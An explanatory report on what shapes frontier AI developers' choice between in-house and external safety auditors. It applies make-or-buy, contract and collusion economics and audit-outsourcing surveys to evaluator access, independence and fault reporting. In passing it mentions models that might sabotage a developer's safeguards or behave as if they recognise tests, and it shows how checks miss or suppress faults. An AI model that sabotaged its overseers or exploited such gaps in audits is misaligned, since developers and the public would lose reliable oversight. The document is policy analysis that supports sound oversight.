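# What shapes AI developers' choice between in-house and external safety auditors

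## Who checks an AI developer's safety, and from what position

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, the developer tests whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, and whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. The developer's own employees can run these tests in-house. The developer can also let an external evaluator, an organisation outside the company, test its models or review its safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes external testing as voluntary as of December 2025, with only a few developers taking much part.

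### What there is to check

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what a safety auditor checks into three layers: the model, the technical systems around it, and the company's decisions. For the model, the auditor checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model really does, and whether its output filters withstand attempts to get round them. For the technical systems, the auditor checks who can reach unreleased versions, whether monitoring catches abuse, how staff respond to an incident, and how well the company protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. For the company's decisions, the auditor checks who may approve a release, what the board hears, and whether the company keeps its published safety commitments.

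A clean result in one layer is weak evidence about the others. A review of the monitoring systems can show whether staff would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A company can pass a governance review while its technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies on file when it suffered a large data breach in 2017. Attackers got in through known vulnerabilities that nobody had patched.

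The layers also call for different people. Testing a model takes scarce specialists, and the results go stale quickly because attack methods and models keep changing. Ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed to check the surrounding systems, and a governance review needs mainly interviews and documents. Brundage and colleagues found that, up to the end of 2025, outside assessors worked mostly on models and paid comparatively little attention to governance or safety culture. Cost can't fully explain this pattern, because governance reviews are cheap and many firms can do them, so one might expect developers to outsource them first.

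### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how many hacking tasks it completes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. An audit checks a claim or a practice against a stated standard, such as whether the company ran those hacking tasks before release, as it had promised in its policy.

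News coverage often uses "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and the literature distinguishes them in different ways. Brundage and colleagues, for example, apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models. The distinction matters because an audit needs a standard, and standards for frontier AI are still new. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, which they define as involving deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist in December 2025. Most of the outsiders who had tested models by then were evaluators.

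### Where the checker can stand

The developer's own safety team is closest to the work. Anthropic's staff, for instance, wrote an analysis of sabotage risk, the risk that the company's models might undermine its work or safeguards.

Internal audit is a separate function that reports to the board and checks whether the company's controls work, including the safety team's. Its staff may be employees or people from an outside provider. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such assurance yet covered AI developers' governance and organisational controls. Their example of how to staff the function was Monzo, a British bank that began with a fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. In between, it used co-sourcing, in which an in-house team owns the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for parts of the work.

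Gomez and colleagues' example of co-sourcing at an AI developer is the review of Anthropic's sabotage report by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. The review fits co-sourcing only loosely, because the paper does not describe an internal audit department running it and also uses it as an example of an in-house team seeking outside credibility.

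Paid contractors are further removed from the developer. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, evaluates Anthropic's models and red-teams them (deliberately tries to make them misbehave). Anthropic pays for this work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR, the main example of an unpaid non-profit, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Government institutes are further removed still, since the state employs their staff. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

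An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the developer's offices or systems for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, enough to observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to the staff who make them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic by mid-October 2026. The developer may or may not pay an embedded evaluator. Anthropic chose both Accenture and METR for embedded work but pays only Accenture.

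### Independence in fact and in appearance

An evaluator is independent in fact when it is free from interests and pressures that could change its findings, and independent in appearance when outsiders have reason to believe it is. An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other, since an honest reviewer may have a relationship that looks like a conflict of interest, and a compromised reviewer's paperwork may show no problems.

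More than 100 AI researchers proposed minimum terms for evaluators in a public letter on 18 September 2026, AFP reported. They said evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture may fall short on the second term, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Research on financial auditors partly supports the concern. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing third-party AI audits, cites a finding that auditors do lower-quality work when the client signals that it may buy other services from them later. It also cites a study in which the prospect of such sales did not reduce the quality of independent expert reports on takeover targets. None of this is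 evidence that Accenture has softened a finding.

AI companies do not pay METR for its evaluations, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that its free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", that it shares a building with some AI lab staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. If he is right, a rule against all such ties would also exclude many of the people able to do the work.

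### Discovering a problem and reporting it

Financial auditing has an old formula for this tension. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out:

*audit quality = P(discover) × P(report, once discovered)*

DeAngelo's definition is one of the two most cited, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng's *Measuring Audit Quality*. The other, by DeFond and Zhang, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, still see little agreement on the term. DeAngelo's definition is useful for AI safety because it separates two ways an auditor can fail. However, her phrase about the market's judgement makes it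 a definition of the auditor's reputation. Without that phrase, it describes the actual probability that the auditor succeeds, which is what matters for safety.

Insiders are more likely to find problems. They see the training runs, remember past near misses and can ask the engineer who built the safeguard. In Brundage and colleagues' survey, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Outside evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. A voluntary standard in the field says that at least 20 are often necessary. Part of the case for embedding outside evaluators at a developer is that it could reduce these limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators'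 understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own.

Outside evaluators should have a better chance of reporting safety problems than in-house teams, because their salaries and promotions don't depend on the release date. An in-house team works for a company that also wants to release its models, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

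Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that insiders discover 80% of serious faults and report 40% of those, while outsiders discover 40% and report 80% of those. Each group then reports 32 of every 100 faults. The insiders know about another 48 that they don't report, while the outsiders leave only eight unreported but never find 60. If an employee's access let the outsiders discover 70% of faults and they still reported 80% of those, they would report 56. But the gain shrinks if working inside the company makes them less willing to report, and it disappears if their reporting rate falls to about 46%.

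That second possibility is more than a debating point, and DeAngelo had worked out a mechanism for it in another paper of the same year. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her argument:

- An auditor learns a client's business over time, so later audits cost less than the first one.
- Competing bidders anticipate this and offer a first-year fee below cost, expecting to recover the loss from later fees.
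- The winning auditor then has money at stake if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage over it.
- The auditor's other clients restrain it. If it covers up for one client and the truth comes out, it may lose the rest.

She concluded that large audit firms with many clients are more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and that the link between a firm's size and its ability to discover problems was vague. Even so, her argument applies well to AI, where it raises doubts about evaluators' independence. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator has few other clients to lose. For an unpaid evaluator, access to the next unreleased model can create the same incentive as a future fee.

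A contract can also directly reduce the chance of reporting. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. It also notes that HireVue, another such vendor, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading its audit.

There is a complication on the discovery side as well. An outsider can be worse at finding faults overall and still be worth having, provided it finds different ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a model of audits in which AI agents do some of the reviewing, makes this precise by counting only the faults that the audited party has already missed. The chance that a second reviewer catches one of these is

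*1 − P(both miss) ÷ P(the first reviewer misses)*

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer misses 20 faults in 100 and an outsider working alone would miss 40. If their blind spots are unrelated, the outsider would catch 12 of the developer's 20. If the outsider borrows the developer's tests and assumptions, both might miss the same 16 faults, and the outsider would catch only four. The paper also assigns values to reporting, from 0.6 for the least independent outside reviewer to 1.0 for the most independent, and zero when the reviewer and the reviewed are the same. Those values are assumptions, and nobody has measured their equivalents at a frontier developer.

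Who a safety team reports to also matters. A team that tells its managers about a fault may get it fixed before release without the public hearing of it. Investors, users and governments can't tell whether the team got a fault fixed, found nothing, or found a fault but failed to persuade managers to fix it.

### From invited testers to embedded evaluators

Outside testing of frontier models started by invitation. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists to red-team GPT-4. When it released the model in March 2023, it described the exercise in the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Government institutes later began testing models before release. By the end of 2025 METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, and OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's systems. These were exceptions, and outside testers still usually examined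 a model at a single point in time.

The arrangements changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers had not expected. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would give similar access. Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and on 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

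Developers thus have more ways to arrange a safety check than they had three years earlier, and they still largely decide for themselves which to use. What leads a developer to keep a check in-house, give it to outsiders or split it between the two? And how does that choice affect which problems are found and which of them people outside the company learn about?

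## Economic models of doing the checking in-house or buying it

A company that needs a part, a service or a safety check can produce it in-house or buy it. Economists have studied that choice since 1937, when Ronald Coase, a British economist, asked why firms exist if markets can supply whatever a firm does for itself. He answered that "the operation of the market costs something", a line Melese and Franck quote in a paper on government agencies' make-or-buy decisions. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms, monitor the work and settle disputes. When these transaction costs exceed the cost of managing employees, the firm does the job itself.

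The American economist Oliver Williamson turned Coase's idea into a predictive theory based on three features of a transaction: how much the work depends on assets or knowledge specific to one buyer, how uncertain it is, and how often it recurs.

### Specific knowledge, uncertainty and frequency

Knowledge is specific when it loses most of its value outside one relationship. Someone who has spent six months learning how one developer's training systems fit together can't sell much of that knowledge to another developer. By then neither side can easily replace the other, so each can demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Employment limits this bargaining because a manager can assign the work.

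Specialised knowledge isn't always specific to one developer. A virologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen has rare skills, but she can use them on any developer's model. The theory therefore predicts that developers will buy her kind of testing and keep in-house the checks that depend on knowing their own systems, such as whether their monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its training. This fits Brundage and colleagues' finding that outsiders worked mostly on models. But specific knowledge, like cost, can't explain why outsiders did so few governance reviews, because the skills for those reviews transfer easily between companies.

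Uncertainty matters because nobody can write a contract for events they haven't thought of. Suppose an evaluator agrees to test a model's hacking ability for two weeks, and on the third day the model starts to behave as if it recognises the tests. It would be more useful to drop the plan and investigate this behaviour, but that may require more time, different access and a later release. An employee can ask a manager for these, while a contractor has to renegotiate. Uncertainty pushes the work in-house when only one supplier knows the buyer's systems. If the buyer could easily switch suppliers, it would do that instead.

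A permanent team has fixed costs, such as recruitment, computing infrastructure and secure offices. A developer that releases a model every few months can spread these costs over many checks, which favours doing them in-house. Monzo's move towards in-house internal audit is consistent with this, although one bank is weak evidence. Frequent work can also make an external auditor more attractive, because repeat audits get cheaper, but it makes the auditor dependent on the client, as DeAngelo described.

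Overall, the theory favours in-house checking for the parts of a frontier developer's work that are hardest to understand from outside. But it assumes that the buyer gets the same product either way. That is reasonable for a brake pad but not for a safety check, whose value depends partly on somebody other than the developer doing it.

Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, addressed a similar problem when he asked why governments rely so heavily on public bureaucracy when people believe it is inefficient. He argued that bureaucracy, like any other way of organising work, suits some transactions and not others. His main example was foreign affairs, where a government needs probity, meaning loyalty and rectitude in doing the work. A diplomat who receives a bonus for each signed treaty has a reason to sign bad ones. Secure jobs, flat pay and extensive rules weaken the incentive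 to cheat as well as the incentive to work fast.

Safety checks need probity too, but the theory leaves open whom the checker should be loyal to. A developer worried about theft of its model's weights wants a checker loyal to it, and its own employees are the obvious choice. Users and governments want a checker loyal to them, which is an argument for a state institute. *Governance as integrity* (2019), a case study of internal oversight at the United Nations, examines independence alongside probity and criticises Williamson's framework as a way to analyse oversight bodies. The difficulty is that an internal overseer has to serve an organisation while staying independent of the people who run it.

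### What a contract can't specify

If a developer hires an outsider, it has to describe what it is buying. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled what happens when no contract can fully describe the quality of a service. Their main case was prisons, where a government can employ a warden or pay a private contractor to run the prison. In both cases the two sides agree on a basic service and a price, and leave out the many situations that nobody foresaw.

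The manager, whether employee or contractor, can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or into improving quality. The government can observe this effort but couldn't prove it in court, so neither side can write it into the contract. The contractor has more control than the employee. He can hire cheaper guards for the prison without asking the government, as long as he still delivers the basic service, while an employee would need its permission.

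Let *e* be the effort spent on cutting costs and *i* the effort spent on improving quality. Cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*. Quality effort brings a gain of *β(i)*, after its costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so he stops when a little more effort would bring him less than 1 per unit. The terms *c′*, *b′* and *β′* are the saving, damage and gain per unit from a little more effort.

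| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1* | *β′(i) = 1* |
| Contractor | *c′(e) = 1* | *½ β′(i) = 1* |
| Employee | *(λ/2) [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1* | *(λ/2) β′(i) = 1* |

The contractor's condition for cutting costs omits *b′* because he keeps the whole saving while the government bears the loss of quality, so he cuts too much. He also does too little to improve quality, because he has to bargain for payment and in the model he gets half the gain. The employee has to take the damage into account, since the government won't approve a cut that does more harm than good, but he gets at most half the benefit of any idea. How hard he is to replace is measured by *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1. The government can't use his ideas without him when *λ* is 1, but at lower values it can hire someone else and keep part of the gain,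 which weakens his incentives further.

Costs are therefore always lower with a contractor, but quality can be higher or lower. Contracting out works well for rubbish collection, where cheap labour does little damage, and for weapons, where a contract can set performance requirements. In-house provision is better when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or employees have about as much reason as contractors to pursue them. Hart and colleagues thought prisons came close to meeting these conditions.

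A contract for a safety evaluation can set the number of tests, the hours and the delivery date, but it can hardly specify how long the evaluator should spend investigating a strange result. An outside firm controls its own staff and methods, so it can reuse an old test set or assign junior staff without breaching the contract. It also has a stronger reason than an employee to invent better tests, which are valuable in a young field. Hart and colleagues found the same tradeoff in schools, where cost-cutting may do great damage and innovation is probably important, and they could not draw a clear answer from their propositions.

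They expected competition to help with schools, since parents can move a child to a better one. They were less hopeful about hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skipped care to save money. Readers of a safety report are more like the patients, because until something goes wrong, an evaluation that missed a fault looks the same to them as an evaluation of a model without one.

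The case for employees depends on the basic model's assumption that the government cares about the welfare of everyone except the manager. The government therefore uses its power to refuse permission to limit corner-cutting. A developer with an in-house safety team has the same power, but much of the harm from a missed fault may fall on other people, so the developer might approve the cheaper test set. In-house checking would then lose its main advantage in the model and keep its main weakness, which is that employees have only a weak incentive to improve anything.

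Hart and colleagues also considered officials who act in their own interest. A corrupt politician contracts out too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a prison contract than a warden will pay for a job he could lose the next day. A politician who wants to reward public-sector unions keeps too much in-house. Similarly, some managers at an AI developer might prefer an outside firm that will be grateful for the contract, while others might prefer an in-house team whose careers they control.

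Putting the overseer's staff on site doesn't remove the problem of control. The paper gives the example of Esmor, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where the US immigration service had officials on the premises. According to the service's own report, Esmor told its guards not to share information with those officials and, several months before a riot there, encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer is in a similar position, since a desk and a laptop are of limited use if the developer's staff won't talk.

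### When the checked party can buy silence

Poor work is only one way for a check to fail. A checker may do the work well, find the problem and keep quiet because silence pays. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, showed how coalitions inside an organisation can reduce both the effort that supervisors make and the information they pass on. His model has a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. It runs as follows:

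1. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard, and the principal doesn't. With an easy job, the agent can pretend that it is hard, work less and collect the same pay.
2. The principal hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of how easy the job is and sometimes finds nothing. She can hide proof but can't invent it.
3. If she finds proof that the job is easy, the agent stands to lose his comfortable arrangement. He offers her a share of it to say that she found nothing.
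4. The principal foresees this offer. To beat it, he has to promise the supervisor a reward for such proof at least as large as the amount the agent would pay to hide it.

The principal can thus keep the supervisor honest, but only at a cost. At an AI developer, the agent might be the team that builds a model, and the supervisor an in-house safety team or an outside evaluator. A promotion, a renewed contract or early access to the next model can take the place of cash.

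*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) applied the idea to company audits. Shareholders are the principal, and a manager knows things about the business that they don't. The shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing in the model but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. The optimal contract may specify random external audits.

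Kofman and Lawarree found that raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe he may offer, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. In an invented example, exposure would cost the manager 10, so he will pay the internal auditor up to 10 for silence. The shareholders must then offer the auditor at least 10 to report him. If they raise the penalty to 50, they must offer at least 50.

An external auditor who refuses bribes breaks this link, and the shareholders needn't pay for one every time. Say the manager gains 10 by hiding a fault and loses 50 if an external audit exposes it. If an audit would always expose the fault, a one-in-five chance of an audit is enough to cancel his gain, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. If each audit costs 8, the shareholders then pay 1.6 on average. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be in-house checks on every release, plus outside audits that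 the staff can't predict.

Kofman and Lawarree found auditors useful only if they have good information and the manager's liability is high. An evaluator with an ordinary user's access may lack that information, and a manager who would lose little from exposure has low liability.

The shareholders also have to carry out the audits they promised. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that by the time an audit is due, the principal may have learned enough that a costly audit is no longer worthwhile. Random audits are also hard to enforce, because an outsider who sees no audit this year can't tell whether the principal broke its promise or the random draw didn't require an audit. A developer that promised surprise audits could address the enforcement problem by having someone else make the draw.

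It also matters whether evidence can be forged or only hidden. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can only hide it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that under this condition, the possibility of collusion adds no cost for the principal if the supervisor monitors the agent's effort. Kessler (2004) studied third-party audits in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* and found that the frequency of audits is irrelevant as long as the auditor is honest or can only conceal evidence. If someone can forge the evidence, the principal gains from frequent audits as well as accurate ones.

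A complete log of a test run is fairly hard evidence, while a company's written answers to questions are softer because the reviewer can't easily check them. METR relied mostly on such answers when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. The argument for frequent outside checks is therefore stronger where evaluators have to rely on what the developer tells them.

Collusion can also start before anyone has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a supervisor who takes payment to stop monitoring. It finds that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. Frontier AI testing often doesn't meet this condition, since it is expensive and may find nothing. The equivalent would be an evaluator and a developer who agree on a narrow scope because both would prefer a result that raises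 no concerns, and their final report could still be entirely accurate.

### Example one: how many faults get reported

DeAngelo's formula allows the models' competing effects to be compared on one scale. The figures below, again illustrative, group outside auditors by how much access they have.

| Who checks | Discovers | Reports, once discovered | Discovers and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
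| Outsider with little access | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Outsider with deep access | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Outsider with deep access who fears losing the client | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

An outside evaluator with little access finds half as many faults as the in-house team but reports slightly more. An outsider with deep access finds nearly twice as many faults as one with little access, but fear of losing the client leads it to report slightly fewer. To report as many, it would have to disclose about 51% of the faults it finds (0.36 ÷ 0.7). Below that rate, a developer's critics would learn more from an evaluator who sees less and doesn't depend on the developer.

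Transaction-cost theory explains why deep access is valuable, and the collusion models explain why it is risky.

A developer can also use both. If the in-house team's successes are unrelated to those of the fearless outsider with deep access, at least one of them reports 75% of faults (1 − 0.68 × 0.37). If the outsider is afraid, the figure is 56%. Shared blind spots would lower both figures, but using both checkers still gets more faults reported than using either alone. This is some support for combining in-house and external checks, as Kofman and Lawarree did.

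### Example two: what the developer gains

A developer chooses an arrangement by comparing what each one brings in with what it costs, rather than by the share of faults reported. This second illustration uses arbitrary units, say millions of dollars. The leak, which could be a theft of model weights or trade secrets, costs the developer 300.

| | External audit | In-house check |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility with customers, investors and officials | +12 | +2 |
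| Fees or staff | −2 | −3 |
| Delay to the release | −4 | 0 |
| Expected loss from a 1% risk of a leak | −3 | 0 |
| **Net at a 1% leak risk** | **+3** | **−1** |
| **Net at a 3% leak risk** | **−3** | **−1** |

The developer hires the outside auditor if the risk of a leak is 1%. At 3%, the expected loss rises from 3 to 9, and in-house checking becomes the better choice. The two options are equally good at about 2.3%. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within a percentage point, so a company's heads of security and public policy could assess the same proposal in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

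In this example, the in-house check loses money at every leak risk, and the external audit breaks even at a leak risk of 2%. Above that level, a developer free to skip both would do so. The example leaves out one reason real developers test their own models, which is that a fault that surfaces after release can hurt the company. It still shows that the decision to check at all depends heavily on whether a law, a customer or the developer's own published policy requires it.

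The public value of a safety check includes preventing harm that the developer doesn't pay for. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would cost people outside the company 400, for an expected harm of 40, and that reporting the fault prevents the harm. At the rates from the first example, an outsider with deep access prevents 63% of the expected harm, worth 25.2, and an in-house team prevents 32%, worth 12.8. With a 3% leak risk and the developer's own gains and losses included, the external audit is worth 22.2 in total and the in-house check 11.8, but the developer would still choose the in-house check.

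An external auditor is not always better for the public. Some of the 12 in credibility may be business that the developer takes from its rivals, which is no gain to society. Without the credibility benefits, the totals are nearly equal, at 10.2 and 9.8. If stolen weights would also cost the public 100, the external total falls to 7.2 and in-house checking is the better option. Better security for external audits would therefore benefit both the developer and the public.

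The developer could also hire an outsider and give it little access. If readers of the report can't tell how much the evaluator saw, the developer still gets its 12 in credibility. Suppose the fee stays at 2, the loss from delay drops to 1 and the expected loss from leaks drops to 0.3. The developer then nets 8.7, compared with 3 for deep access at the lower leak risk, but the share of faults reported falls from 63% to 36%. This option is profitable only while readers treat all external reviews alike, so evaluators have a reason to publish what access they had.

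### Whose auditor is it?

Each model starts with someone who sets the terms and wants to know the truth. This is a government in Hart and colleagues' model, an owner in Tirole's, and the shareholders in Kofman and Lawarree's. When no law requires an audit of a frontier developer, nobody quite fills that role on the public's behalf. The developer picks the evaluator, agrees the scope and decides whether to repeat the evaluation.

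An AI developer's board and shareholders are the closest match to the principal in the Kofman and Lawarree model. They want to hear about faults that managers are hiding, and the model is a good argument for giving a board its own auditors. However, shareholders also gain from an early release, and if it causes harm, they bear only part of it. An auditor could report honestly to them without the public learning anything.

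Vafaï (2015), in *La collusion dans les firmes*, allowed for collusion between the principal and the supervisor as well as between the supervisor and the agent. He concluded that a firm does best to deter every form of collusion. This is more reassuring for people inside the firm than for people outside it, whose losses don't enter the firm's calculation.

Customers, insurers and investors can partly substitute by refusing to deal with a developer that nobody has checked. The 12 for credibility in the second example represents that pressure, and would be much smaller if these groups didn't care about checks or couldn't tell a good one from a poor one. A government can make itself the principal by requiring audits, though developers may then try to capture the people who write the rules.

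Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 result also assumes that the external auditor is honest. But an evaluator with only a few possible clients has reason to keep each of them happy, and there is field evidence of paid auditors slanting their findings. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) drops the assumption. In its model, an auditor may be honest or dishonest, and the principal can't tell which. Deterring collusion means rewarding every auditor for refusing a bribe, including those who would have refused anyway. Allowing collusion avoids these rewards, but dishonest auditors then make audits a weaker deterrent.

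If nearly all auditors are honest, tolerating the few who aren't may be the cheaper course. That reasoning suits losses a company can absorb repeatedly, such as padded expenses, but applies much less well to a rare and very large accident, because one auditor who stays silent could be enough to let it happen.

The two auditing examples show how much the assumption matters. The manager gains 10 by hiding a fault and loses 50 if an audit exposes it. If the outside auditor finds and reports 63% of faults, the chance of an audit has to be about 32% to deter the manager. If the auditor fears losing the client and so reports only 35%, the chance has to be about 57%. And if the manager would lose only 20 from exposure, that second auditor couldn't deter him even by auditing every release, because his expected loss would be 7, less than the 10 he gains.

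## Studies of which organisations outsource their own audit and inspection work

Companies in other industries have long chosen between employing their own internal auditors and hiring them from an accounting firm. Researchers in several countries have asked executives how they made that choice, and the answers show how well the theory of specific knowledge, uncertainty and frequency explains it. Both professions had an interest in the outcome. Accounting firms stressed their expertise, flexibility and cost, while internal auditors stressed their knowledge of the company, their loyalty and their usefulness in a crisis.

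### Company-specific knowledge and the volume of work

Reed (2002), in *Management control systems and boundaries of the firm*, summarises an American survey that Widener and Selto published in 1999. They drew a random sample of 600 listed companies with more than 500 employees and got 83 usable replies. They calculated the share of each company's internal audit hours that outsiders worked and looked for what predicted it. Companies outsourced less when the work depended on company-specific knowledge or when they used internal audit often. The full model explained 53% of the variation in outsourcing.

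Speklé, van Elten and Kruis (2005), in *Sourcing of Internal Auditing*, repeated the study in the Netherlands, sending nearly the same questionnaire to the finance chiefs of the country's 450 largest companies. Of the 131 that replied, 56 had no internal audit, and 66 of the others gave usable answers. Of these 66, 32 did all the work in-house, 30 combined employees with outsiders, and four outsourced everything. The same two factors again predicted outsourcing, this time explaining 65% of the variation.

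The Dutch measure of specific knowledge covered nine aspects of the work, including reliance on proprietary information, contact with management and contribution to strategic plans. The measure of frequency combined the number of audits and audit reports with sales and headcount, so it reflects a company's size as well as how much auditing it needs. The table gives the model's predicted share of hours outsourced. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

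| Size and use of internal audit | Low specific knowledge | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53% | 26% | −1% |
| Average | 37% | 16% | −5% |
| High | 21% | 6% | −9% |

The negative values come from fitting straight lines to the data and can be read as zero. Specific knowledge affects outsourcing most among small companies and light users, which outsource about half of their auditing if it is routine. Large companies and heavy users outsource a fifth of equally routine work, presumably because they have enough of it to keep their own specialists busy.

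The 65% figure probably overstates how much these two factors matter. The researchers scored specific knowledge by asking how far each of the nine aspects applied to in-house work and subtracting how far it applied to outsourced work. A company that outsources nothing can only guess at the second number, and for some questions the researchers entered a zero. That raises the company's score, so the measure of specific knowledge partly reflects the outcome it is meant to predict. When Speklé and colleagues looked only at the 30 companies with experience of both arrangements, the predictors' effects ran in the same direction but explained only 22% of the variation, or 13% after adjusting for the small sample and the number of predictors. The Dutch team also borrowed its questionnaire from the American study, which makes the agreement between the two less reassuring.

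The direction of causation is also uncertain. An in-house team may develop company-specific methods because it is in-house, and an outside firm may stick to generic checks because it serves many clients. Speklé and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they can't tell whether the companies' choices were efficient.

With those reservations, the findings suggest that a frontier developer with an internal audit function would staff most of it with employees. Much of what its auditors need to know is proprietary, and they would have plenty to audit, since Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. But 43% of the Dutch companies that replied had no internal audit function. Speklé and colleagues guessed that these companies used other controls as a substitute. An AI developer might regard its safety team as a substitute too, although a team that reports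 to managers can't give the board an independent assessment of their performance.

### Why uncertainty made no difference

Transaction-cost theory also predicts that companies will keep uncertain work in-house, but neither survey found this. In the American data, companies that didn't outsource reported more difficulty monitoring auditors' work, but that difficulty didn't predict how much a company outsourced once the researchers accounted for specific knowledge and frequency.

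Speklé and colleagues had expected uncertainty not to matter, for two reasons. A company can keep a core team and hire outsiders when its workload peaks, so it doesn't have to choose one arrangement for everything. Senior managers also rarely know enough about auditing to judge an auditor's work, so employing the auditor gives them little extra control over its quality. The Dutch finance chiefs found in-house auditors slightly easier to monitor, but this had no detectable effect on what they outsourced. One explanation the researchers offer is that outside firms are careful because they have a reputation to protect.

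The first of these reasons has limited relevance to frontier AI. The Dutch survey measured uncertainty by how much a company's business activity varied and how predictable its need for auditing was. A developer can schedule extra staff for a busy month but not for a discovery nobody anticipated. The surveys don't show whether uncertainty about such discoveries makes employees preferable to outside auditors.

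The second reason applies well to AI developers. Few board members could judge the quality of a test of a model's biological capabilities. A board that employs the testers can set their priorities and pay, but it may be no better at recognising careless work than a board that hires a contractor. Either board would need someone with technical knowledge to review the testing.

### Cost and the supplier's competence

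Carey, Subramaniam and Ching (2006) surveyed 99 listed companies for *Internal audit outsourcing in Australia*. Of these, 54.5% relied entirely on their own staff for internal audit, and the rest outsourced some or all of the work. Companies were more likely to outsource if they believed that it saved money and that the outside provider was technically competent. These are executives' perceptions, and executives who had already hired an accounting firm had reason to think well of it.

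The Australian results also complicate the Dutch finding about size. Among companies that had previously done internal audit themselves, the larger ones were more likely to outsource it, which Carey and colleagues had not expected. Smaller companies were using outside firms to set up internal audit for the first time. The two countries' results may be compatible, because the Dutch study measured the share of hours outsourced while the Australian one recorded whether a company outsourced at all. A large company could employ dozens of auditors and still hire a specialist firm for one difficult area. Or size may have no consistent effect.

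Competence was also a factor in New Zealand, where Jiang and Van Peursem (2008), in *Internal audit outsourcing practice and rationales*, found that access to quality was an important reason for outsourcing. Their study included only 17 companies that outsourced, and 11 of those had started outsourcing recently.

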